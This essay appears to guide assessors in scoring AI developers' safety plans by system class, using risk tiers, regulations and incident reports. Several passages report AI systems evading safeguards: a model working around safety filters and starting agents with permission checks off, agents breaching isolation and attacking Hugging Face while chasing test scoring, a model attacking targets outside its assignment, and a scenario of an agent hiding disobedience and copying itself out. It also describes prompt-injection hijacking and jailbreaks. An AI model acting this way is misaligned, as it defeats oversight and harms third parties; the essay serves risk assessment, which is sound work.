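A proposal that makes autonomy central is the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). It counts how many of three properties a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, scores one because it is brilliant at a single task. OpenAI's o3 scores two, for generality and intelligence. A system with all three would need a mathematical proof that people can control it. (A fourth tier, for systems above a very high computing limit, would be prohibited pending an international agreement.)

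Under this scheme, Tarn's assistant might score two and its agent three, a distinction that capability thresholds miss. But the downloadable model would score no higher than the assistant, even though Tarn can't take it back. A simple count also gives AlphaFold and the early chatbot model GPT-3 the same score, because GPT-3 was general but not very competent, even though hardly any safeguard would suit both.

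### Expected harm

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting AI systems by their expected harm. Under the proposal, each tier would have safeguards set in advance, and a developer shouldn't deploy a system if those safeguards couldn't reduce its risk to an acceptable level. The memo came out of a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened, where experts from government, industry, universities and civil society worked towards a common standard.

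When both the likelihood and the severity of a harm can be estimated, they determine the tier. In the memo's illustration, an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while 95% and 5% chances of the same harms might both be unacceptable. Regulators can use these estimates to compare frequent minor harms with rare serious ones, and to judge a safeguard by how much it lowers likelihood or severity. Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is a promising place to start because organisations already report many attacks. AI will also probably break into weak systems before well-defended ones, so data on minor harms should be available before major ones occur.

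Many harms don't allow such estimates. If people lost control of an AI system, for example, the outcomes could vary so much that a single figure for severity would mean little. For these harms, the memo recommends sorting systems by scenario. A system belongs in the highest tier if a harmful scenario has fully come true, and in a lower tier if only parts of it have. In one such scenario, an agent might ignore an instruction, hide this from the user, and finally copy itself to an unsupervised server. The developer would sort by capability alone only where scenarios don't work either.

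The proposal therefore treats capability testing, the method developers rely on most, as a last resort. Caputo and colleagues accept that these tests are relatively simple to run and avoid some difficult guesswork. But a test shows only the minimum a model can do, since better tools or prompts may get more out of it. Models also have uneven abilities, so one that does poorly in one area may do well in a closely related one. And test results don't measure how likely anyone is to misuse an ability or get past the safeguards.

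The preferred method needs estimates of likelihood and severity, but none of the twelve developers in SaferAI's study publishes them. Governments know more than companies about what malicious groups can do, and the memo suggests they should share this knowledge. An independent assessor would usually have neither the company's test data nor the government's intelligence.

Two other parts of the proposal are easier to adopt. One is the safety buffer, a margin that keeps borderline systems from being placed in too low a tier. Suppose the boundary between two tiers is a 5% chance of serious harm, and the estimate could be wrong by two percentage points. Any system with an estimated risk above 3% would go into the higher tier. More accurate measurement would justify a smaller buffer. Higher tiers would need larger buffers, and stronger evidence to reduce them, because a mistake there would do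 more damage.

Anthropic similarly treats Mythos 5.1 as if it passes the CB-1 capability level, because it can't say with full confidence whether the model does. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, but still restricts access to the biology research abilities that could be used for both good and harm.

A developer can classify a model repeatedly, starting before it exists. The developer first forecasts the model's abilities from the planned computing power, data and design, and assigns it a provisional tier. Some safeguards have to start then, particularly protection of the weights, because a thief could copy them during training. Tests at checkpoints during training show whether the forecast was too low. The developer tests again after pretraining, the long first stage of training, and after the later stage that teaches the model how to behave. Forecasts are less reliable for specialised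 biology models and for models that get better results by reasoning for longer.

After release, a system can move to a higher tier without its developer changing anything. A skilled group of attackers may appear, or someone may discover a new jailbreak (a way to get a model to ignore its safeguards). New scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools or organises its work, may also make an old model more dangerous. Retesting every old model each time would be expensive, so Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping models trained with similar data and computing power and testing one from each group. That would work only if similar models gain similar abilities from the same scaffolding, which they say researchers still need to establish.

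Even with good estimates, a tier of expected harm isn't enough to choose the criteria for a plan. Tarn's agent and its downloadable model could be equally dangerous for different reasons, and need different promises. In the Oxford proposal, good safeguards can also move a system into a lower tier. This is sensible for a regulator, but an assessor who is about to score those safeguards can't start by assuming they work. Expected harm before safeguards is more useful for deciding how demanding the benchmark should be.

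### Manner of deployment

The remaining way to classify systems is by where the model runs, what tools and permissions it has, how long it works without a person checking, and who can use it. Outsiders can find most of these facts on a product page. They also largely determine which safeguards are possible, so they make the best starting point for classes.

Classifying AI systems by deployment alone would put a downloadable model that struggles to write an email in the same class as one that could help design a weapon. It is better to classify systems by deployment and make the benchmark's requirements stricter for more capable ones.

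Internal use is easy to overlook because it has no product page. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their work, and the company's monitoring caught it working around safety filters and broken permission checks. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These behaviors appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic thinks the model was trying to finish its assigned task. A promise to vet customers would not have helped, because the users were Anthropic's own employees.

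The clearest reason to classify deployed systems instead of models is that Anthropic released the same weights as two systems, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anyone can use Fable, but it has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that only certain American organisations could get it at launch.

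In one cybersecurity test, Anthropic gave Mythos known crashes in an old version of Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked it to turn them into working attacks. With safeguards off, Mythos succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Fable has the same ability in its weights, but a monitor screens every conversation using the model's internal activity, and a second model decides whether to block the suspicious ones. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Anthropic concludes that Fable is no more useful for cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 and doesn't report separate cyber results for Fable.

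Most users would rarely notice the difference. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced the previous pair, reported that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A third system, Claude Security, has the same weights. It uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs, and it is open to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. Those customers benefit from Mythos's abilities but cannot ask it for whatever they like.

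An assessor should focus mainly on how Anthropic vets and monitors Mythos customers, and on the quality of the filter for Fable. Because the two systems share a model, a thief who copied the weights would have both. Anthropic describes breaking Fable's filter as extremely difficult but possible, and a user who did so would have something close to Mythos. The assessor should therefore record which systems share a model and expect the same protection of the weights for all of them.

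### A procedure for assigning classes

The assessor first lists each model and every way people use it: the developer's apps, the API, downloads, special access for selected customers, and use by the developer's own staff. For each of these, the assessor records the model's tools, default permissions and users. Most of this information is in product pages and system cards, and the assessor can ask the developer for the rest.

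The assessor then asks six questions about each entry.

| Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Can outsiders download the weights? | Open-weight class |
| Do only the developer's staff use the system? | Internal class |
| Does the developer relax safeguards for selected users? | Restricted-access class |
| Can the system change things outside the conversation without a person approving each action? | Agent class |
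| Has the model reached a capability threshold, or come within the margin of error? | Stricter required levels |
| Does the developer offer the system for a use that the law bans or treats as high-risk? | Check the legal requirements as well |

A system that fits none of the four classes in the table is a hosted assistant. The capability question needs the same thresholds for every developer, because the companies' own levels don't match and some companies have none. How much risk those thresholds should allow is a separate dispute.

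The assessor asks all six questions even after answering yes to one, because a system can belong to two classes. If a vetted customer uses Mythos 5.1 as an agent that edits the company's code, the plan needs good promises about both vetting and permissions. The assessor should combine the criteria from both classes and, where both include the same criterion, use the more demanding level. The assessor should not average the two benchmarks, because strong promises about vetting could then offset weak ones about permissions.

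Any of these events should make the assessor ask the questions again:

- The developer posts the weights, or somebody steals them.
- The system gains a tool or permission, or users no longer have to approve its actions.
- The developer admits a new group of users or loosens a safeguard.
- A new test, jailbreak or piece of scaffolding shows that the model can do more than earlier tests suggested.
- New kinds of attacker appear, or the law changes.

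Tarn's assistant belongs in the hosted assistant class. Its agent can send email and make payments, so it belongs in the agent class unless a person approves each action. Its smaller model belongs in the open-weight class.

Suppose Tarn's large model scores above the biology threshold and the smaller one scores just below it. The assistant and the agent both get the stricter levels. The smaller model should get them too, because its result is within the margin of error and Tarn can't recall the copies if the test was wrong.

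People who download the smaller model could also attach tools to it and make their own agents, so Tarn should test the model with tools attached before posting it. Tarn's release still isn't in the agent class, because Tarn can't control the permissions on somebody else's computer. If Tarn supplied its own agent software with the weights, it would choose the default permissions, and both classes would apply.

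If Tarn offered the assistant to hospitals for diagnosing disease, the assistant would stay in its class, but the assessor would also check Tarn's preparations for the EU's duties on high-risk systems. If Tarn's engineers used the large model to write the company's code, the inventory would need a fourth entry, in the internal class.

### How sorting can fail

A reasonable rule is to create a new class only when an important safeguard works for some of the systems in an existing class and fails for others. A difference in price or brand name doesn't justify one. Six yes-or-no questions can produce 64 combinations, too many to write a benchmark for each. Even five benchmarks would take a lot of work. SaferAI's single benchmark took 780 scores, so five of that length could require 3,900. In practice the number would be lower, because few developers have systems in every class and some criteria,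 such as who makes the final decision, need only one score per company.

Developers also have a reason to stay out of the stricter classes. Caputo and colleagues warn that competition gives companies a reason to cut corners, especially on their most capable systems. A developer that sets its own capability thresholds can put one just above its latest model. Classes based on deployment have loopholes too. An agent that asks for approval might do so only once, with a button that accepts every later action. A company might describe a model as restricted but give access to anyone who fills in a form, or say it hasn't released a model's weights after sending them to thousands of recipients it calls research partners.

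The assessor should therefore assign the class based on how the product normally works. The EU's rules on systemic risk show how to handle disagreements. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a provider whose model exceeds the computing threshold can contest the presumption that it presents systemic risk, but has to show from the model's capabilities that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, after considering criteria that include, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data. An assessor can similarly put a doubtful system in the stricter class and leave the developer to produce evidence that it belongs elsewhere.

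New tools are a harder problem, because a developer can add them overnight. If Tarn let its assistant send email, the assistant would become an agent, and a business that had bought it because of its earlier score would be relying on a score for a different product. Tarn already has an agent, so the assessor would have scored its plan for that class and could apply that score to the assistant the same day. If a developer has never offered an agent, the assessor should mark the system as unscored until somebody has assessed the plan against the agent benchmark. The assessor should also publish every score with its date and a list of the tools and permissions it covers, so that buyers can see when it is out of date.

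## Drawing up a risk profile for each class

After sorting a developer's systems into classes, an assessor draws up a risk profile for each class, recording what could go wrong and what might prevent it. Profiling takes time, but an assessor who has profiled agents for one developer can reuse most of the work for the next, changing only what differs, such as the tools an agent comes with.

### The steps

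The assessor starts by listing the harms that a class of system could cause. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers begin the same task with published lists of AI risks. It says they should leave out a risk only if scientists agree that it's negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and should write down the reason. Because lists miss dangers that nobody has thought of, it also recommends open-ended red-teaming by the developer and by outsiders. This might reveal, for example, that a model which learned nothing dangerous in training becomes useful to an attacker who pastes in enough scientific papers. An outside assessor usually can't run such tests, but can search system cards and incident reports for harms that the lists leave out.

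The profile should then trace each harm from a feature of the system to the person who gets hurt. Caputo and colleagues begin with the model's characteristics and follow the chain of causes. When hidden instructions on a web page hijack Tarn's agent, the chain starts with the agent's access to the user's inbox and ends when a stranger receives the user's bank statements.

Campos and colleagues borrow two techniques for this from nuclear power and aviation. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to everything that could have caused it. An assessor working backwards from the stranger with the bank statements would also notice that the agent could attach the wrong file, with no attacker involved.

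The assessor next estimates likelihood and severity, which is easier for each step of a route than for the whole route because some steps leave evidence. Researchers can measure how often an agent obeys hidden instructions, even if nobody knows how many web pages contain them. Where numbers would be guesswork, the assessor writes a scenario instead. Caputo and colleagues think some harms, such as damage to fundamental rights, may be inherently hard to quantify. They want scenarios to cover failed safeguards and AI systems that cause trouble only in combination.

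The assessor also compares each harm with what could happen without the system. For Tarn's assistant, the alternative may be a weekend of searching the web. For its agent, it might be a human assistant, who can also send email to the wrong person. For its downloadable model, it's the models that people can already download. This last comparison can mislead, because if every developer argues that its model adds little to those already available, each release makes the next one easier to justify. An assessor can guard against this by also recording how the risk compares with a world in which no such model is available.

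The assessor then lists the safeguards and matches each one to the step of the route it could block. Some safeguards are run by people other than the developer. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, 2026) describes nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands the screening of biological materials and the people who order them. Two detect misuse and share the warning signs, and three deter attackers through early warning, attribution and a fast response to outbreaks.

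An AI developer can promise only a few of these, and the assessor shouldn't credit it with the rest. But the others affect how much danger remains, and for whom. RAND thinks cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual, while higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught are more likely to discourage a state programme.

Finally, the assessor states how uncertain the profile is by giving a range for each estimate and recording what kind of evidence supports it and which models that evidence covers.

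### One route worked in full

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) works from a capability test to an estimate of deaths for one kind of harm, an epidemic that one person or a very small group starts deliberately with an engineered virus. It leaves out anthrax and state weapons programmes, which need separate analysis.

Such attacks are very unlikely at present because the attacker would have to find a suitable virus, make it in a laboratory, and carry out an attack without getting caught. Righetti's main estimate concerns a future AI system that helps with the laboratory work and the planning. He defines that help in terms researchers could test. A randomised trial would have to find that an additional 10% of people with science or engineering degrees could make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts would have to judge AI-assisted attack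 plans "satisfactory".

His model has six parameters: how many people there are of each type, what share of them could make a virus, how many would still get caught or stopped, how many would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people would die. The table gives some of his central estimates.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs who could make a virus (of about 150,000) | 20% | 40% |
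| Science and engineering graduates who could (of about 20 million) | 1% | 11% |
| Other people who could (of about 200 million) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Chance of such an epidemic in a year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

Multiplying the rows won't give exactly these totals, because Righetti used ranges for the parameters, ran simulations and reported the middle result. He also assumed that well under one person in a million would try in any year, and that AI help would double this rate among people without a biology doctorate.

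Most of the increase in people capable of the laboratory work would come from science and engineering graduates. AI help would raise the number of capable graduates from 200,000 to more than two million, and the number of capable biologists from 30,000 to 60,000. A developer that tested only whether its model helps expert biologists would miss most of the danger on this route.

The estimates are very uncertain. With AI help, Righetti's 90% range for the annual chance is 0.15% to about 13%, and the low end equals his central estimate without AI. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower figures of 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with it. Their agreement gives the estimates some support, but they all worked from the same model, and there is no record of past epidemics of this kind to check the figures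 against.

Righetti's figures assume no further safeguards, as a profile should at this stage. The assessor can then ask which number each safeguard would change. A good request filter lowers the share of people who could make the virus. Screening DNA orders raises the share who get stopped, and a fast response to an outbreak lowers the number of deaths. If Tarn's chat assistant and downloadable model both reached Righetti's threshold, they would start with the same figures. The filter would then lower the share of people who could make the virus with the assistant, but not with the downloadable model.

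Researchers have since run a randomised trial of the laboratory step with 153 novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of participants with access to AI models completed the set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. If the two groups were about the same size, about four people completed the tasks with AI models and five with only the internet.

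A difference of one person is no reason to think that AI made the novices worse. By a standard statistical calculation, the result is compatible with anything from a drop of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7. A gain of 10 points therefore looks unlikely for these models and tasks, but a smaller gain could still matter. If the share of capable graduates in Righetti's model rose from 1% to 3%, their number would triple.

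The trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable one with models from 2026. Righetti notes that AI performance on biology tests has been improving quickly, so an assessor shouldn't assume the result holds for a newer model. A trial of laboratory work also can't show whether AI would help someone plan an attack or make them more likely to try. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, describes studies in this field as snapshots because it's so hard to test the whole route.

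### The five profiles at a glance

Hosted assistants, agents, downloadable models and internal systems are classes taken directly from the sorting questions. Specialised biological models need their own profile because refusal training, one of the main safeguards for other systems, doesn't work on them. A restricted-access system has mostly the same profile as the assistant or agent it is based on, adjusted for any safeguards the developer has relaxed.

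| Class | Leading harms | Safeguards that matter most | Safeguards that do little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat assistant | Help for attackers; harm to vulnerable users | Request filters, refusals, account checks, help for users in distress | Limits on tools |
| Agent with tools | Hijacking by hidden instructions; damaging actions that nobody requested | Narrow permissions, approval, isolation, monitoring of actions | Filters that check only the user's request |
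| Downloadable model | Misuse after someone removes the refusals | Leaving out dangerous training data, tests on altered copies, staged release | Account bans, monitoring, filters on the developer's servers |
| Specialised biological model | Design of more dangerous pathogens | Leaving out sensitive data, vetted access, screening of DNA orders | Refusal training, chat filters |
| Internal system | Agents acting outside their task; theft of the weights; misuse by staff | Isolation, tests before internal use, monitoring, authority to stop | Customer checks, conditions on public release |

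### Hosted chat assistants

Righetti's route is among the most serious for a hosted assistant, since a chat model could coach someone through the laboratory work. Other kinds of misuse also begin with a request for help that the developer has a chance to refuse. Guerra points out that people can get around the protections on closed models too, so the profile shouldn't assume that refusals and filters always work.

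Some assistants may also harm the people who use them. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI denied this. That October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week.

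An assessor can tell from that figure how many people might be at risk, but not how many of them the assistant harms, because many would have been in danger anyway and a good reply may help. A scenario is more useful here, such as a teenager who talks to the assistant every night for months while its replies gradually become less careful. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and a filter that checks one message at a time could miss the change.

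Some safeguards against misuse work badly for this harm. Closing an account makes sense when a user keeps asking how to build a weapon, but closing a suicidal user's account could cut off someone who needs help. The more important safeguards are recognising distress over a long conversation, directing the user to crisis services and giving children extra protection. Most safety plans omit this harm because they concentrate on catastrophes. The assessor should still include it, because the profile covers what a class can do to people whether or not developers have written about it.

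### Agents with tools

A chatbot usually causes harm when somebody acts on its output, whereas an agent can cause it directly, as Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They chose 30 prominent agents from 95 candidates and recorded 45 pieces of information about each, using public sources up to 31 December 2025. Twelve of the agents were chat applications with tools, five worked mainly through a browser, and 13 were platforms for automating business tasks.

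Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, making 240 entries across the 30 agents, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them. Information was missing for 44% of the safety entries for chat agents, 60% for browser agents and 66% for business platforms. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers test the underlying models, but those tests can't show how a model behaves once it has tools, memory and access to someone's accounts.

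An empty entry doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, because Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four agents. The index is therefore good evidence of what customers can find out, but weaker evidence of how dangerous the agents are.

It also shows that agents differ in who controls the safeguards. ChatGPT Agent asks the user to approve sensitive steps such as a purchase. The researchers found that Perplexity's Comet browser carried on without such approvals once a user had given it a task. Security researchers had already reported ways for malicious web pages to hijack it. HubSpot's business platform requires approval by default, but customers can set up agents that start automatically and act without it.

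HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will build, and the customers can't inspect the underlying model, so the profile for such a platform should record which safeguards the developer sets and which it leaves to customers. The assessor should also check for basic controls such as a stop button. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, and four had none despite being able to work on their own.

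Agents can also cause harm when nobody is trying to misuse them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

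No employee can approve every action of 1,200 agents, so a profile for agents that work in large numbers needs to include limits on what they can access and whom they can contact. The profile also needs to include group-wide monitoring, because one agent's messages might look harmless until someone sees what the others are doing.

In simulated tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

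The institute ran Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, so the result reflects the danger before safeguards better than what a customer would see. The rate could be very different with other tools or kinds of task. But it more than quadrupled between two models from the same developer, so an assessor who relied on the older model's result would have badly underestimated the newer one.

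### Downloadable models

The main danger with a downloadable model is that someone removes its refusals and uses it for an attack. Guerra's team tested several open-weight models and found that they were about as capable as the leading models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. A team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested 21 popular models and found that people could tamper with all of them, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

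Open-weight models sometimes have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. GLM-5.2 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by only a few months on cybersecurity and biology tasks. It refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, while Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity test. Z.ai's hosted service and the downloadable model have the same weights, but they need separate risk profiles because the service can have protections that the download lacks.

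Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed the testing of 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation criteria they propose for such models, and most met none. They argue that existing tests mostly suit closed models and miss the risks particular to open release.

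A developer might instead promise safeguards that survive tampering. Guerra describes this as the ideal but says it's unclear whether researchers will ever achieve it, so the assessor should want evidence before relying on such a promise. Keeping the weights private would remove the problem, but it would also give up the benefits of open-weight models, which support research and let organisations run them without depending on another company. Measures further along the route to harm, such as screening DNA orders, still work however the model has been altered, but they depend on people other than the developer.

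### Specialised biological models

A specialised biological model works on data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, and scientists use it to design proteins or predict how a virus might mutate. The same prediction could help someone make a vaccine or get round one. The model can't assess a user's intent or refuse a request, so safety depends mostly on controls outside the model, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains.

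RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have rated these tools. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the researchers divided the field into eight categories, found 1,131 tools and selected 57 advanced ones to assess. They considered what misuse each tool could help with, and how mature and available it was.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case assessment. More than 60% of the Red tools are open source, so vetting users would come too late for many of them.

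The researchers deliberately selected advanced tools, so an assessor shouldn't conclude that nearly a quarter of all biological models are dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) also focuses on tools that contribute materially to biological design and mostly leaves out those for harmless analysis. The index is most useful for choosing which tools to examine more closely. RAND acknowledges that existing assessments are mostly static. It is developing an observatory to track new tools and a calculator for developers to assess their own, though it says the calculator won't serve as a safety certificate.

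Zakaria points out that many of these tools need only modest computing power to build. Many will therefore fall below the computing thresholds in the European and American laws, and their developers may never publish a safety plan. An assessor is more likely to use this profile when a large developer offers a biological model alongside its other products.

For a developer that still controls access, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes matching access to the level of risk and checking who the users are. Guerra notes that scientists already manage access to human genome data to protect privacy, while keeping it open to legitimate research. User checks won't stop a vetted person with bad intentions, so the developer also needs to monitor use.

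The need for expertise may limit misuse for now, but agents could change that. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who expects people to put biology questions to an agent that runs several specialised tools and explains the results in ordinary language. If Tarn added a biological model to its products, the assessor should trace the route to harm through that model and the agent together, because separate profiles could make each look safer than the combination.

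### Systems used only inside the developer

Outsiders know least about internal systems. Staufer and colleagues left them out of their index, and no comparable survey of internal systems seems to exist. The evidence comes mostly from incidents and from what developers choose to disclose. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in one of OpenAI's tests.

Anthropic reported a rate of under 0.01% for Mythos 5.1's workarounds. At a company whose staff received ten million outputs a month, even this low rate would allow for almost a thousand cases each month. The rate also covers only the behaviour that the monitoring caught.

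The weights could be stolen at any point from training onwards. An employee might also misuse the model, or an agent could damage the company's code or interfere with its safety research. The usual comparison with people doing the same work is hard to make here, because a company may run far more agents than it could hire engineers.

The assessor should check when each safeguard begins. If a plan promises protection "before deployment", the developer may mean release to the public, and its staff could use a dangerous model for months without that protection. A promise to test the model before wide internal use would prevent this. The plan should also name someone outside the research team who can shut the system down, because the researchers may be reluctant to interrupt their own work.

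An outsider will rarely have enough information to estimate how likely these harms are, so most of the internal profile will consist of scenarios. The assessor should ask the developer for incident records to see which scenarios have already happened, even in part.

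## Writing the benchmark for each class

The assessor turns a risk profile into a benchmark by writing criteria. Each criterion describes something the developer should promise in its plan and includes a scale for scoring how fully the developer does so.

The assessor looks at each serious route to harm for steps the developer could block. For example, hidden instructions could make Tarn's agent leak a user's bank statements. Training can make the agent less likely to obey such instructions, narrow permissions can keep it out of the inbox, and an approval request can stop the email. Each of these safeguards deserves a criterion, but closing the user's account does not, because the user did nothing wrong.

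Some promises apply to every class of system. If Tarn appoints someone with the authority to stop a dangerous release, that authority covers all its products. Criteria for such promises go into a common core, which the assessor scores once for the developer. The other criteria go into modules, one for each class. The assessor would score Tarn on the core and three modules.

### What belongs in the core

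The core answers a serious objection to scoring by class, which is that developers make many of their most important safety decisions for the whole company. A chief executive who can overrule the safety team can do it for every product. Employees who are afraid to report a problem with the agent are probably afraid to report one with the assistant too. If Tarn is badly run, a high score for its assistant could mislead a hospital into trusting promises that Tarn won't keep.

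Some evidence supports this view. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports how 76 experts rated 27 measures that AI developers could take. They most often considered it effective to report safety incidents and share security information, with 70% to 91% agreeing, depending on the kind of risk. Risk assessments and outside audits before release also ranked highly. These ratings are opinions, but the measures ranked highly are all ones a company would normally organise centrally. The law also supports this view. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes the plan that SB 53 requires as "enterprise-wide".

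The objection is right about who makes the decisions, but it doesn't follow that one set of criteria is enough. Even if Tarn promised an outside audit before every release, an auditor who tested only the hosted assistant would learn little about what a stranger could do with an altered copy of the downloadable model. The core can include the promise to hire auditors, and each module can specify what they need to test.

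Three subjects clearly belong in the core: governance, security of the weights, and reporting.

On governance, Campos and colleagues want a named senior manager to be responsible for each risk. A separate executive, often called a chief risk officer, should challenge those managers but not make the decisions. The board should oversee senior management, and internal auditors should report to a board committee so that the business can't easily silence them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a similar structure. A large company can satisfy the code's rules on responsibility if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk isn't also in charge of research or products.

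A core criterion should ask who does each job, whatever their title, because job titles are a poor guide to whether a company has assigned responsibility for safety. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI is the main business of some developers and one product among many at others, and that there is little guidance on how to divide responsibility in each case.

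On security, the Code requires a developer to say which attackers, including its own staff, it intends to keep out, and to protect the weights until it publishes or deletes them. For Tarn's smaller model, these requirements cover only training and the months before release. After that, the assessor has to rely on the module for downloadable models.

A good core criterion for incident reporting would combine the Code's broader definition of an incident with SB 53's 24-hour deadline for emergencies. The Code counts the theft of model weights as an incident in itself, while SB 53 counts it only if someone dies or is hurt. The text of SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows 15 days to report most critical incidents but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the Code, a developer has two days to report its model's involvement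 in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

### Where requirements can come from

An assessor can draw the rest of the benchmark from the Code and SB 53. The table compares what the two require a developer to put in its plan and shows where each subject fits in the benchmark.

| Subject | EU Code | SB 53 | Part of the benchmark |
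|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Measurable risk tiers, with reasons for choosing them | Thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe | Modules |
| Safeguards | Safeguards needed at each tier | How the developer applies safeguards after assessing risk | Modules |
| Decision to proceed | How the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable | How it reviews risks and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Core |
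| Timing of tests | Points at which it runs extra, lighter tests | No separate item | Modules |
| Forecasts | When it expects to pass its highest tier so far | No separate item | Core |
| Outsiders | Whether governments and others influence its decisions | How it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Core |
| Security | Security measures needed at each tier | Protection of unreleased weights | Core |
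| Incidents | No separate item, though the Code requires reports | How it identifies and responds to critical incidents | Core |
| Governance | Who is responsible for what | Practices that ensure the company follows the plan | Core |
| Updates | How it revises the plan | What triggers a revision | Core |
| Standards | The plan must be "state-of-the-art" | How it uses official standards and best practices | Core |
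| Internal use | No separate item | Risks from internal use, including a model that evades oversight | Internal module |

A developer could address every subject SB 53 lists and still have a weak plan, because the law only requires it to describe its approach to each one. SB 53 is therefore more useful for choosing subjects than for setting levels. It also covers only catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't cover harm to a teenager over months of conversations with an assistant, so the assessor has to write that criterion from the risk profile.

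The Code is more demanding. Developers must leave a safety margin in case a test underestimated the model or someone later gets round a safeguard. The safety chapter formally applies to models, not systems, but developers are supposed to consider the software that others may build the model into. They must also choose safeguards that suit how they release the model and that withstand attempts to jailbreak or retrain it. These requirements are probably the best official basis for separate modules.

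Assessors already use the Code as a standard. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the Code's measures with the plans of several large developers. But many of the Code's requirements concern the separate report on each model. An assessor who judges a plan by one of these requirements should say so, because a developer could follow the Code exactly and still lose points.

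Campos and colleagues offer a way to work out how strong a safeguard needs to be. They pair an indicator of risk, such as a model's score on a hacking test, with an indicator of control, such as the number of successful jailbreaks each month. When the risk indicator reaches a set threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching one. If the developer can't achieve that, it stops development until it can. Any two of the risk threshold, the control threshold and the developer's risk tolerance determine the third.

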